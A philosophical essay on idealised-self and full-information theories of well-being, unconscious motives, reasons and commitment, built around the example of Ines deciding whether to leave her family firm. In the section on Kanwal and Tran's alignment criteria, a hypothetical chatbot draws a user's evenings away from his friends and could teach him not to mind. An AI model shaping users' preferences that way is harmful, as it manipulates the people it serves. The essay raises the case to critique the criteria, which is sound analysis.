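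Peter Railton's 1986 account relies instead on what the improved self would want the actual self to want. His character Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. His improved self, Lonnie-Plus, knows all about Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, but need not want a drink himself. This difference matters because a fully informed person would have many desires that are of no use to anyone else, such as a longing to solve an equation that Lonnie can't read.

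Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the improved self cannot want the actual self to have an irrational desire. Suppose the best cure for Lonnie is a foul-smelling local tea, but nothing his improved self, Lonnie-Plus, could tell him would give him good grounds for drinking it. Then Lonnie-Plus could not reasonably want Lonnie to want the tea. On this view, the improved self's recommendations depend on what it could reliably convey, not on everything it knows.

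David Lewis argued in 1989 that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if people would value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance. A man wondering about life on a hill farm would have to imagine the lambing, the mud and the February evenings in detail. If he then wanted to want that life, it would be a value for him. Lewis appealed to second-order desires to account for addicts, who desire a drug without valuing it.

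Michael Smith (1994) held that what a person has reason to do is what a fully rational version of her would want her to do in her actual circumstances. He adapted Watson's example of a squash player who loses and is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he got close. If the player were fully rational, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand, but his rational self would advise the angry player to leave the court. Smith's rational self must also make its desires coherent, and Smith expected all rational selves to agree in the end.

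In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described *coherent extrapolated volition*, a goal for a powerful AI system. The system would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would then act where those wishes agreed. People's present wishes would also guide how it made the prediction.

All five proposals use an improved self, but they look for different things in its preferences.

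| Proposal | Question about the improved self | Where a meta-preference comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Does it still want X? | Only afterwards, if the person cares whether her desires would survive |
| Railton | Does it want the actual self to want X? | In the answer, which is a preference about the actual self's preferences |
| Lewis | Does it want to want X? | In the answer, which is a preference about its own preferences |
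| Smith | Does it want the actual self to do X? | Among the desires that it has to make coherent |
| Yudkowsky | What do all the improved selves want? | In the improvement, which depends on who people now wish to be |

Lewis and Yudkowsky rely most heavily on meta-preferences, so they face Watson's objection that higher-order desires are only more desires. Sobel reports that Smith himself made this point, arguing that a follower of Hume has no reason to consult second-order desires instead of whichever desire is strongest.

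### Comparing lives from one standpoint

Rosati (1995) begins *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* with choices such as whether to lead a religious or a secular life, or whether to go into the arts or business. Whichever life someone chooses, she will become a different person, with different loves and hates, and will come to value some of what that life contains. An improved self that knew what both lives were like could supposedly compare them. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this idea is unworkable.

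Sobel considers how an improved self might learn about the lives. It could read reports, but some information can be gained only by having the experience. So it must live the lives, and if it lives them one after another and remembers them all, the earlier ones will affect how it experiences the later ones. Someone who remembers first kisses from many lives cannot find out what another first kiss would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone.

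The improved self might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But it would then remember pitying people without faith when it was a nun and pitying nuns when it was a scientist, with no way to choose between the two judgments. Sobel added that a mind with so much knowledge might go mad, or find its actual self so pathetic that it wished that self dead. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, people may love their first home partly because they can't remember a thousand others.

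*Against utilitarianism* collects several replies. Stephen Campbell thinks the improved self could compare lives two at a time and rank them accurately, if not with perfect precision, much as people compare flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa denies that the improved self needs to take up the viewpoint of each life, because he doesn't see how knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. Murphy points out that a theory that requires less than full information might escape the objection.

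Murphy's reply works well for Lonnie, whose improved self needs to know about dehydration but doesn't have to experience every illness. It works less well for someone choosing between a convent and a laboratory, who mostly lacks information about what it would be like to be a different person. Tupa's reply also has a difficulty. If knowing what a life is like isn't the same as evaluating it, the evaluation must come from something else in the improved self, and a defender has to explain what that is and why it should survive the improvement.

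### The order of learning

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had been inclined to accept idealising theories, worries that someone may arrive at different values if she learns the same things in a different order. He gives the example of a man who meets a woman called Suzy, moves to Delaware with her, reads the Stoics because she loves them and makes friends with libertarians. If he had read something else first, he might have cared about quite different things. Even if an idealised self eventually learns everything, the order in which it learns may still affect its values.

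A defender could vary the order and average the results. This works if the order only adds noise, but if one order produces a contented nun and the other a contented scientist, the average is a lukewarm interest in both lives that neither of them has. A better reply, which a reader made to Gwern's survey, is that a theory of well-being need not rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness need not specify an exact number of hairs. If some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable for her.

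This reply is reasonable when there are few disagreements, but when there are many, idealising leaves open most of the questions people hoped it would answer.

### When the improved self is a stranger

Even a single, definite improved self may have no authority over the actual one. Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's paper explains Rosati's view that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition behind desire-based theories, that the standard for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to her own ends. An improved self with a changed personality might fail that test, and its advice might bind her no more than a well-informed stranger's would.

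Carlsmith illustrates the worry by imagining a mind that could possess full information, which would be nothing like an ordinary person who had read more widely. His example is "galaxy Joe", a descendant of his own mind with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which compute something he can't explain to an ordinary human. He says it's a bit like happiness, and that the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is "no". The ordinary Joe could create a field of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. It's hard to know whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone mad. If an ant were expanded into a mind of this size, few people would think the result revealed what the ant truly valued.

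Sobel replies that people often take advice from those who know more without finding it alienating. A visitor who asks local people about restaurants doesn't feel threatened by the desires their answers will give her. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to something in the child, even if the child doesn't want it yet. Sobel's reply is convincing for restaurants, because the visitor's palate stays the same and she can soon check the advice. With galaxy Joe, the faculty needed to check the advice has changed along with the desires.

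Rosati's objection also concerns what kind of person to be. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati argues that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations, although her personal ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that her ideals can be *part* of those motivations. A shy woman who longs to be bold would then not have to treat either her shyness or her longing as external to herself, since the idealisation includes both. But including both doesn't determine which of them she should have afterwards.

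Rosati later proposed "two-tier internalism", under which the desires that count are those a person would have under improved conditions, but only if she finds those conditions authoritative when she is, in Sobel's words, "sober and aware". This makes the improved self less alien to the actual person, because she has approved the way of producing it. It also makes the result depend heavily on her opinion of that method.

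### What justifies improving a desire

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch raised a problem that would remain even if the improved self were definite and familiar. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to put a fresh battery in her watch, because there is a correct time that the watch might fail to show. If whatever the watch showed *was* the time, a fresh battery would not make it more accurate. In the same way, Enoch argued, improving someone's desires makes sense if they are supposed to detect what is good for her, but not if they are what make things good for her.

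Another justification for idealising is that it may give more plausible answers. Enoch objected that many theories could be designed to do this, and that a good theory needs more in its favour. People do try to imagine their options more fully when they are unsure what to choose, but he thought they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact about what is worth choosing. He allowed that someone who admits to revising the ordinary idea of value is in a better position.

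Sobel answers that the improvement does track an independent fact, but one about the *option*, not its value. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours, keep her equally hungry and vary the order, so that, for example, the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first spoonful. They can try to make sure she knows what each flavour tastes like without having any view about which should win. Sobel borrows the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's idea of a "perfect forecast", both emotional and intellectual, of what getting the thing would be like.

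Sobel adds that a desire based on a mistake is, in one sense, not a desire for its actual object. A woman who longs to marry her sweetheart, but is wrong about what the marriage would be like, wants the marriage she imagines. Informed desires respond to what their objects are really like, which is why people call them what they "really" want. Sobel therefore thinks that someone who bases well-being on desire has a reason to prefer informed desires that doesn't depend on an independent standard of value. Enoch held that such a theorist should start from actual desires, because they connect a person's good with who she is now. Sobel replies that people are often more alienated from some of their actual desires than from those they would have if they knew more.

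This is a good answer to Enoch as far as information goes, but it doesn't justify everything idealisers want to do. One of Carlsmith's examples is Harriet, who sadistically wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. She may predict the suffering perfectly, so removing her desire would make her nicer without making any of her desires more accurate.

The ice cream test also assumes that the taster returns to the same state after each spoonful, but people don't return to their earlier state after ten years in a convent. Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide the perfect forecast, so his answer to Enoch is only as strong as the replies to his own 1994 objection.

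### Who picks the procedure

Carlsmith compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a slot reserved for its goal. An engineer could make Clippy cleverer and check that the slot still held the same words. But he could also read the goal in the slot without improving Clippy. People have no such slot, and if their values are whatever the right procedure produces, nobody can choose that procedure by checking that it leaves their values unchanged.

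Some procedures for idealising preferences are clearly bad, and others are hard to classify. Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too now sees it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had opened her eyes. One suggestion is to distrust influences that would work whatever their message, like an orator who can convince people of anything. But this would also cast doubt on people's attachment to their home towns, since most would have become attached to any town they grew up in. It may also fail to rule out the novel, which may work only because of its content.

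Carlsmith considers three ways to pick an idealisation procedure. One is to find a procedure that is best whatever anyone thinks of it. Full information is the most promising candidate, because someone who has it knows everything there is to learn about the world. But knowing the facts doesn't settle how she should resolve a conflict between a desire and a wish to be rid of it, how much an elegant principle should count against a strong intuition, or why she should trust her calm judgments over her passionate ones. She could borrow standards such as simplicity from science, where simple theories have often turned out to be true, but it's unclear why simplicity should matter for value if there is no independent truth about it.

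Another way is to use the person's actual attitudes, as Yudkowsky does when he appeals to who people wish they were. Carlsmith has three objections:

- She may be torn about procedures as well as about everything else. Telling her to settle this by the best procedure is like telling a divided committee to vote on how to vote.
- Her meta-preferences get to judge her other preferences, which invites Watson's objection again. If she values consistency, that is one value among many, and it isn't obvious why it should be able to eliminate the rest.
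- She can't be wrong about the procedure itself. Some people would choose one that locked in their present beliefs before they learned much.

People revise their methods of reflection in response to the results. For example, a woman who found that her favourite way of reflecting would make her stop caring about her friends might reasonably reject it.

Using someone's idealised attitudes to decide how to idealise her is circular unless something else fixes the procedure. This is the problem with replying that someone who wants to lock in her beliefs would not want to if she were more idealised. Carlsmith tried adding checks. For example, ten copies of him might think for a thousand years, and take no step that another ten copies would reject after a further thousand. But he could see no reason to stop at ten copies or a thousand years, and every check seemed to need another.

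### Why the resulting self's approval is too easy to get

Almost any idealisation procedure can produce a self that approves of it, so this approval does little to justify the procedure. Suppose someone brainwashes a man into caring only about how many paperclips exist. He will be glad it happened, because his conversion will result in a great many paperclips. The same reasoning works for most goals, because a goal is usually more likely to be achieved if someone has been made to pursue it.

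A few procedures would fail the test. If the brainwashing left the man with his old hatred of manipulation, he might condemn it. But this makes the test worse, because a more thorough manipulator who removed that hatred too would pass.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a test of this kind for AI systems. They argue that such systems inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern how preferences change instead of treating them as fixed targets. They write θ for a person's preferences, which change over time, and τ for the whole course of her interaction with the system. One of their requirements, reflective endorsement, is

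D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where D measures how dissatisfied she is with that course when she judges it by her final preferences, θ_T, and ε is the most dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate. D is high if she would then think that some readily available alternative would have been better.

Suppose Martin wants to spend one free evening in ten with a chatbot and the rest with friends. After a year of charming conversation, he wants to spend six in ten with it, and he is delighted with how the year went. D is close to zero, so the chatbot meets the requirement. It would do so even more easily if it had also taught him not to mind what had happened to his friendships. The requirement does detect some harmful products, such as apps that people use compulsively and later regret using. But it has the same weakness as approval by an improved self, because the system has helped shape the person who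 judges it.

Besides endorsement, Kanwal and Tran require a limit on how far a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. If Martin would still have wanted one evening in ten without the chatbot, the chatbot has moved him by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and a limit of 0.2 would rule it out. However, an AI cello teacher that raised his wish to practise from one evening in ten to six would have moved him just as far. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for education the baseline might be a human tutor. The AI teacher might then pass, because a good human teacher could have had the same effect. But then the distinction between good and bad influence depends mostly on which baseline the designers choose.

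Kanwal and Tran also require that a system not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would stop the chatbot from telling Martin that his friends dislike him, but not from being better company than they are. It would not exclude the egoist novel either. They call their requirements "meta-preferences", although designers would impose them and Martin may have no such preferences himself. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that deciding which changes are improvements requires further value judgements, and that whether someone endorses a change depends on when they are asked. For example, Martin might be delighted after one year but lonely after five.

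One could ask Martin at the start which kinds of influence he would accept. That would protect him from changes he now fears, but it would also let him veto changes he might have been right to welcome, which is the difficulty with relying on actual attitudes.

### Idealised selves as advisers

Carlsmith concludes that people should stop looking for one idealised self whose values they are bound to accept. They can instead treat the many possible idealised selves as advisers and decide how far to trust each. He often imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see how his actions affect other people. He trusts the ghost partly because it is not much cleverer than he is. If he imagines it copying itself, altering its mind and building a civilisation, he trusts it at first, then less and less as he can no longer follow what it is doing.

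A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed to think that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every idealisation procedure led to it. What the friend would value under certain conditions is one more fact, and he has to choose how to respond to it.

This avoids the circle, but it weakens the explanation of error that made idealising attractive. Carlsmith keeps part of that explanation. In his example, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot, so he is mistaken by the standard of what he already wants. Someone also has a strong case for listening to her idealised selves if nearly all of them agree, for instance that she shouldn't devote her life to eating bricks. But where they disagree, Carlsmith thinks that she must create her values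 by choosing, and he admits that he can't fully explain how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one.

How much to defer to an idealising procedure may also depend on how settled a person's values already are. One reader pointed out to Carlsmith that hoping all procedures converge is safe only for people who are still unsure what they value. The hope could seem safe for everyone, since if the procedures don't converge, no outcome is better than another. But someone with firm convictions could lose something she cares about by deferring to a procedure with a rather arbitrary result.

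### Ines reflects in two orders

Suppose Ines takes a year off to think. She plans to read thirty years of letters from the firm's customers, and to spend several months with Clara, a friend who left her own family's shop and has never regretted it. Let 1 mean that Ines completely favours staying and 0 that she completely favours leaving. She starts at 0.5. Reading the letters moves her towards 1, and spending time with Clara moves her towards 0.

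People tend to interpret new experiences in light of what they already think. Suppose that an experience moves Ines half the remaining distance if it agrees with her leaning or she has none, but only a fifth if it disagrees. These figures are invented to illustrate how the order of experiences could matter.

| Order | After the first experience | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, then Clara | 0.75 | 0.60 |
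| Clara, then letters | 0.25 | 0.40 |

If she reads the letters first, she comes to see her attachment to the firm as loyalty, and Clara's freedom then seems rootless to her. If she stays with Clara first, she comes to see the same attachment as fear of change, and the letters then seem to her like thirty years of demands. Either way, she has both experiences, but she ends up wanting to stay in the first case and to leave in the second.

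More reflection of the same kind would not make the two results converge. If she went through both experiences again in the same order, she would reach 0.64 or 0.36, and with further repetition she would approach two-thirds or one-third. A different rule would change the pattern but might not remove the problem. If every experience moved her half of the remaining distance, for example, her final preference would favour whichever experience came last.

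Each version of Ines would approve of the order that produced her. The one who read the letters first is glad that she understood the firm before Clara could make her cynical about it, and the other is glad that she got away before the letters could make her feel guilty. Under Railton's theory, they would give the actual Ines opposite advice. Sobel's perfect forecast doesn't settle the matter either, because another ten years at the firm would feel different to each of them, and both might forecast their own feelings correctly.

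Her present meta-preferences might help a little. If she dislikes being governed by fear, she may trust the order that starts with Clara. But that assumes her attachment is fear, which the two versions disagree about.

They may still agree on a good deal. Both might refuse to leave the old customers with a careless successor, and both might find it absurd for Ines to keep signing every spring while telling everyone she wants to leave. Ines can act on what they agree on without deciding which of them to become. She could start training a successor now, since she would need to do so whether she left next year or in twenty years.

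## Whether an unacknowledged preference gives reasons or commits the agent

Ines's contract arrives this spring, whatever she might conclude after a year of letters and visits. She may already be loyal to the firm without knowing it, and if so, she may also have a reason to sign that she doesn't know about. Bernard Williams thought people can have such reasons, but only when they could deliberate from the hidden motive.

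### Reasons from unnoticed motives

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams argues that a person has a reason to do something only if it is suitably related to her *subjective motivational set*, or S. This set contains her desires, ways of evaluating things, patterns of emotional reaction, loyalties and projects. An element of S gives her no reason for an action if it depends on a false belief, or if she is wrong to think that the action would satisfy it. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. His desire would explain why he mixed the petrol with tonic and drank it, but he has no reason to do so.

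People can also have reasons they don't know about. The man has a reason to open the cupboard behind him if there is a bottle of real gin in it. Williams adds that an unknown fact gives someone a reason only if it bears fairly directly on what he is doing. Otherwise, we say only that he *would* have a reason if he knew.

A person may also be unaware of something in her own S. Williams holds that an unknown element gives her a reason for an action only if the action could answer a deliberative question that the element helps to form. Suppose a man doesn't realise how much he wants his brother's respect. He could ask "How can I earn my brother's respect?", and "by repaying the money he lent me" is a sensible answer. So his desire gives him a reason to repay the money, even if he has never asked the question. Now suppose the same desire makes him collect model trains, because his brother once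 had a train set and never let him touch it. Buying another locomotive doesn't answer the question, so his desire explains the purchase without giving him a reason for it. Williams thought many unconscious motives are like this, related only symbolically to the actions they cause.

People often assume hidden motives when they talk about someone else's reasons. A man may persuasively deny any interest in his health, and his friends may still say that he has a reason to take his medicine. Williams suggests that they may think he must want to be well at some level. If they dropped that assumption but still insisted, they would be claiming that he has an *external* reason, one that doesn't depend on anything in his S. In Henry James's story "Owen Wingrave", a family of soldiers makes this sort of claim about Owen, who hates everything about military life. Williams doubts that any such claims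 are true. He argues that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts, and that only a motive can do that. Owen would have to reach a new motive by reasoning well, but he has no existing motive to reason from.

Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, objects that the link with explanation can't support this conclusion. If a reason only has to be *capable* of moving someone, almost anything qualifies, because brain surgery could make a person care about counting blades of grass. If it has to be capable of moving her through sound deliberation from her existing motives, the requirement restates Williams's conclusion. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* proposes that Williams was instead analysing what it is to believe that something is a reason. On this reading, to believe that a fact is a reason for you is to believe that it explains why you would act if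 you deliberated soundly. This suits unnoticed motives well, because it concerns what would explain the person's action after sound deliberation, whatever explains it now.

If there are external reasons, Ines may have a reason to look after the old customers simply because they depend on her. Her loyalty would then matter mainly because it made her sensitive to a reason she had anyway.

### Two hidden motives for one signature

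Suppose Ines cares about the customers more than she realizes. Her loyalty could help lead her to ask how she can make sure they are well treated, and one possible answer is to sign for another year. On Williams's view, she therefore has a reason to sign, although she would deny it.

The same loyalty also gives her reasons to do other things. Williams understood deliberation broadly, to include deciding the order in which to pursue projects and working out what would satisfy a desire. Ines could satisfy her loyalty by signing for two more years and then leaving, or by training a successor. Williams also stressed that having a reason to do something is different from having *most* reason to do it, so her wish to leave might still outweigh her loyalty. And if she is loyal only because she wrongly believes that nobody else would supply these customers, her loyalty gives her no reason at all.

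Now suppose her motive is different. When Ines was nine, she went out to play on the afternoon that her grandfather, who founded the firm, died in the next room. She has wished ever since, without knowing it, that she had stayed. Each spring, she signs a contract to stay at the firm, and for a few weeks she feels better. The wish explains why she signs, but it gives her no reason to, because she can't change what she did that afternoon and signing a contract isn't even a poor attempt to do so. Smith's fully rational adviser, who would know all about that afternoon, need not advise her to sign.

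Someone might object that the link is symbolic only because of how this description puts her question. Carrying on the firm could be a sensible answer to "How can I honour my grandfather?", and people have good reasons to do symbolic things, such as laying flowers on a grave. But someone who lays flowers does so because she wants to express her grief, and Ines, as described, has no wish to express anything. If she learned about her motive in therapy, she might come to want to honour her grandfather, and signing might then be a reasonable way to do it, but this would be a new reason arising from a new desire. Or she might lose the urge to sign. Williams's account fits either outcome, because he allowed that deliberation can both add elements to S and remove them.

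Finding a good successor would again help to show which motive Ines has. If she is making up for an afternoon in her childhood, a successor should make little difference to her.

### Consistency with an attitude one cannot find

Suppose Ines unconsciously prefers staying to leaving but consciously prefers leaving to staying. Even if the unconscious preference gives her no reason to stay, it may still make her inconsistent, because the two preferences together violate asymmetry. This leaves open whether she is irrational when she knows about only one of them.

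David Lewis recalled that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different beliefs on different occasions and didn't notice the conflict. His beliefs seem to have been inconsistent before he noticed, and this seems to have been a defect in them, though hardly one to blame him for. So being unaware of a conflict doesn't remove it. But unlike Lewis, who could find each belief by thinking about the town, Ines can't find her preference by thinking about the firm.

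This matters because philosophers disagree about what consistency requires. Take someone who intends to pass an exam and believes that she must revise in order to pass. There are two ways to state the requirement on her:

- *Narrow scope:* if she has this intention and this belief, rationality requires her to intend to revise.
- *Wide scope:* rationality requires her either to intend to revise or to give up the intention or the belief.

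Under the wide-scope version, she can comply by deciding not to bother with the exam. John Broome defended wide-scope versions of several requirements, and cases of bad aims show why they are appealing. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Ruth Chang (2013) imagines someone who wants to kill a person as gruesomely as possible and thinks a chainsaw would do it. Using a chainsaw would be consistent with his aim, but he may have no reason to use one. Similarly, a person who intends to cut off her thumb at noon doesn't gain a reason to do it by intending it. The wide-scope version lets both of them become consistent by dropping their plans.

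The choice matters even more if people can have unconscious intentions. Suppose a man unconsciously intends to ruin his business partner. Under a narrow-scope requirement, he would have to take the necessary steps towards an end that he has never considered and would be horrified to discover.

Niko Kolodny argued in 2005 that "act on it or drop it" often makes the two ways out of a conflict look more alike than they are. He asked whether a person can reason her way out in each direction. Someone who believes that she ought to see a doctor, but doesn't intend to, can reason from her belief to an intention to go. Reasoning from her lack of an intention to the conclusion that she needn't go would be rationalising. Kolodny concluded that many requirements on how people should respond to such conflicts are narrow in scope.

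An attitude that someone can't find creates a similar imbalance, with a less attractive result. Ines can't reconsider her preference for staying because she can't bring it to mind. She could get rid of it only indirectly, perhaps by moving abroad and letting it fade, much as a person might take a pill to make herself believe something. But she can reconsider her preference for leaving. If consistency bound her in the ordinary way, she could reach it by reasoning only if she gave up the preference she knows about and kept the one she has never examined. Someone with hidden greed or spite would likewise have to give up the conscious preferences that conflict with it.

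More plausibly, consistency can be a standard for assessing someone's state of mind without being a rule she can follow. By that standard, Ines's preferences conflict, just as Lewis's beliefs did. If her loyalty happened to fade, she would meet the standard without doing anything to meet it. But she can follow a rule about her attitudes only if she can take account of them. Kolodny's explanation of why consistency seems to put pressure on people supports this. He thought the pressure comes from a person's beliefs about her reasons. If someone believes she has conclusive reason to see a doctor, that belief makes her feel that she must go. Ines has no such belief about staying, so she feels no such pressure, though her yearly shame about neglected customers may puzzle her.

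Once she is puzzled that she has signed every year while saying that she wants to leave, she can ask herself why. If she refuses to, she is ignoring evidence that something is wrong. That is a reasonable criticism of her, but it doesn't imply that she ought to stay.

### What follows from what a person has said

The philosopher Robert Brandom offered a different explanation of how someone can be bound by what she hasn't noticed. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he distinguished the commitments a person *acknowledges* from those she has *undertaken*. Someone who says that a coin is pure copper has undertaken a commitment to its melting at about 1,085 degrees Celsius, even if she would guess a different number. She chooses to make the claim, but she makes it within a practice where people give and ask for reasons, and she doesn't choose what follows from it.

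Brandom extended this to action. One of his examples is "Only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open my umbrella." He thought that when we ascribe a preference for staying dry to someone, we treat inferences of this pattern as good ones for her. If only an awning will keep her dry, she should, other things being equal, stand under it. So preferences seem to have consequences that a person may not have noticed.

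These consequences commit the agent less strictly than the consequences of a claim do. The umbrella inference fails if there is lightning. If the coin melts at the wrong temperature, the person was wrong to call it pure copper, but someone who would rather get wet than carry an umbrella can just stop minding the rain. Like Lewis, the stamp collector with circular preferences has to change something. But Lewis could check a map to find out which of his beliefs was false, and she may have nothing to check that would show which preference to change.

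Brandom's account also needs a starting point, normally something the person has said or done, though she need not have fully understood it. In one of his examples, a man who took a coin known as the queen's shilling from a recruiting officer had enlisted, whatever he thought he was doing. But merely having an unconscious preference isn't saying or doing something. Brandom's distinction therefore explains how Ines could be bound by an unnoticed *consequence* of something she has said better than it explains how an unnoticed preference could bind her.

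She may well have said enough to commit herself. Suppose she tells her cousin that it would be shameful to hand a customer of thirty years to someone who doesn't even know his name. If she is the only person at the firm who knows the names, then leaving this spring without training anyone would be shameful. She is committed to that conclusion, whether or not she draws it. But she would be committed to it even if she had no hidden loyalty and only wanted to annoy her cousin. She can also escape the commitment by admitting that she exaggerated.

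People can commit themselves to meta-preferences in the same way. A man who says that nobody should let envy influence a vote on a colleague's promotion is committed to not wanting his own envy to influence his vote, even if he has never thought about his envy.

### Commitments that a person has to make

Being committed to a conclusion is different from being committed to a person or a career. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* cites Cheshire Calhoun's 2009 distinction between *normative* commitments, to particular values and principles, and *substantive* ones, which shape a life or define what it is about. Calhoun held that people actively make their substantive commitments. Someone can care deeply about her home town, and find it hard to imagine living elsewhere, without having committed herself to it.

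Chang also thinks that a commitment is something a person does. Her example is committing to a man called Harry. Before you commit to him, you see his full bedpan in the hospital as the nurses' problem. Afterwards, you have a special reason to empty it yourself. Chang argues that no belief or desire could explain this change, because you can decide to commit to Harry but can't simply decide to believe that he is special or to want his life to go well. She also denies that committing is endorsing your own desires, because that would direct your attention to yourself, as a narcissist's commitment might, and because an unhappy wife can be committed to a husband she has no desire to help.

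Chang concludes that to commit to Harry is to *will* that his interests be reasons for you. She compares this to stipulating what a word means. If you declare that "glig" means "clearly written, interesting, and insightful", it means that for you. Similarly, when your existing reasons leave you free to commit to Harry or not, your will can create a new reason. Many philosophers find this power mysterious. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang argues that neither ordinary moral principles nor the rules of social practices can fully explain it.

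Chang says that a person has to make a commitment to have one, but that she can make it unconsciously. After a few years of living with Harry, you might find that most of your long-term plans involve him and that you would give him a kidney. You might learn in therapy that you decided to commit to him and hid the decision from yourself.

It is then hard to distinguish an unconscious commitment from a habit. Chang contrasts someone who has committed herself to a legal career with someone who drifted into one because her family were all lawyers. They may work the same hours and turn down the same offers. One possible difference is how easily each would quit. In *A Hybrid View of Commitment* (2024), Alonso describes a man doodling in a coffee shop for no reason. He intends to doodle, but he will stop as soon as a pleasant neighbour arrives. If he sees an obnoxious neighbour and keeps doodling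 to avoid conversation, he becomes harder to interrupt, because he now has a reason that outweighs some others. Alonso holds that commitment combines an intention with the endorsement of a norm, which lets it survive many new reasons to do something else. Intentions formed unconsciously and for no reason are much more fragile.

If Ines has turned down two better jobs, her intention to stay is stable. But fear can also make an intention stable, and Alonso's account requires her to endorse a norm as well. *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* rejects such a requirement, arguing that if committing oneself to an action meant endorsing a principle, akrasia would make no sense, because people do set themselves to do things they think they shouldn't.

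Another way to separate commitment from habit is to look at how someone responds to failure, which also helped distinguish Bratman's policies from habits. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, a paper on whether AI systems could be responsible for what they do, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) quotes the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami. Bilgrami thinks that no disposition amounts to a commitment, not even a disposition to acquire another disposition. A person might be disposed to become addicted to social media without being committed to it. To be committed, she must be ready to criticise herself, or accept criticism, when she falls short, and ready to try to do better.

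Ines partly meets this condition. If her cousin says, "You forgot Mr Duarte's order," she is ashamed and rings him at once, but if her cousin says, "You shouldn't keep talking about leaving," she shrugs. She seems committed to treating the customers well, but not to staying. She can accept criticism for neglecting Mr Duarte without ever having told herself she is loyal to him. But if she sincerely denied that the firm owed him anything, she could hardly accept the criticism, and it would be odd to call her committed.

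Fleig-Goldstein proposes a behavioural test for commitment that doesn't depend on what anyone acknowledges. A system has a commitment if it can keep pursuing an aim as well as its limits allow, by changing its methods when those limits change. If Ines's memory got worse and she started a card index of customers' orders, she would be doing something like this. But an addict with a failing memory might label the places where he hides his drugs just as carefully. This shows that he has an aim, but not obviously that he thinks he is falling short of anything when he misses a dose.

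A commitment made by an act of will, as Chang describes it, also seems too easy to undo. Chang replies that other people often come to rely on a commitment, which makes it harder to abandon, and that some commitments, such as a teenager's to a distant prince, really can end overnight. *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2019) finds Chang's account incomplete and proposes that someone who commits herself holds herself accountable, and so comes under an obligation to herself. This would explain why people sometimes feel that they have let themselves down. But it is hard to see how someone could hold herself accountable for years without suspecting it, unless feeling guilt she can't explain counts as holding herself accountable.

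### Identities that outlast their rejection

If people have commitments only by making them, they should also be able to end them, at least when nobody else relies on them. Justin White's "Backsliding and Bad Faith", in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2023), describes people who try to end a commitment and only partly succeed. One of them, Samantha, has always apologised to calm things down, even when she did nothing wrong. She declares that she is not going to be that person any more, but she apologises again at the next tense dinner.

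White explains Samantha's lapse using the idea of a *practical identity*, which Christine Korsgaard defined as "a description under which you value yourself", such as being a parent or a teacher. White thinks that practical identities have two dimensions. One is how a person sees and values herself, which Samantha changed when she made her declaration. The other is how the world appears to her. To a carpenter, a plank looks like something to saw, and to Samantha, an awkward silence still looks like something to apologise for. This second dimension changes slowly, so people often have *residual* identities, which they have rejected but which still shape what they notice and do.

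Samantha is aware of the conflict, but White also describes a workaholic who sincerely believes his life is well balanced. He takes on extra projects, checks his email constantly, and stays late at the office on the evening of a family event he had promised to attend. Because he has never noticed his identity as a workaholic, he has never rejected it.

These cases are awkward for Chang, who suggests that you can tell whether a specific commitment persists by how things strike you. If Harry's need no longer seems to give you a special reason, that commitment is over. But tension still strikes Samantha as calling for an apology, so by this test she might still be committed to what she has renounced.

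White supplies Chang with a possible answer. He distinguishes seeing a reason to do something from being in a situation that *invites* one to do it. The silence invites Samantha to apologise, but she doesn't see it as a reason to, and she is disappointed when she gives in. If White is right, she can have a residual identity without a residual commitment. He still regards that identity as part of who she is, and thinks she should take responsibility for it rather than disown her lapses.

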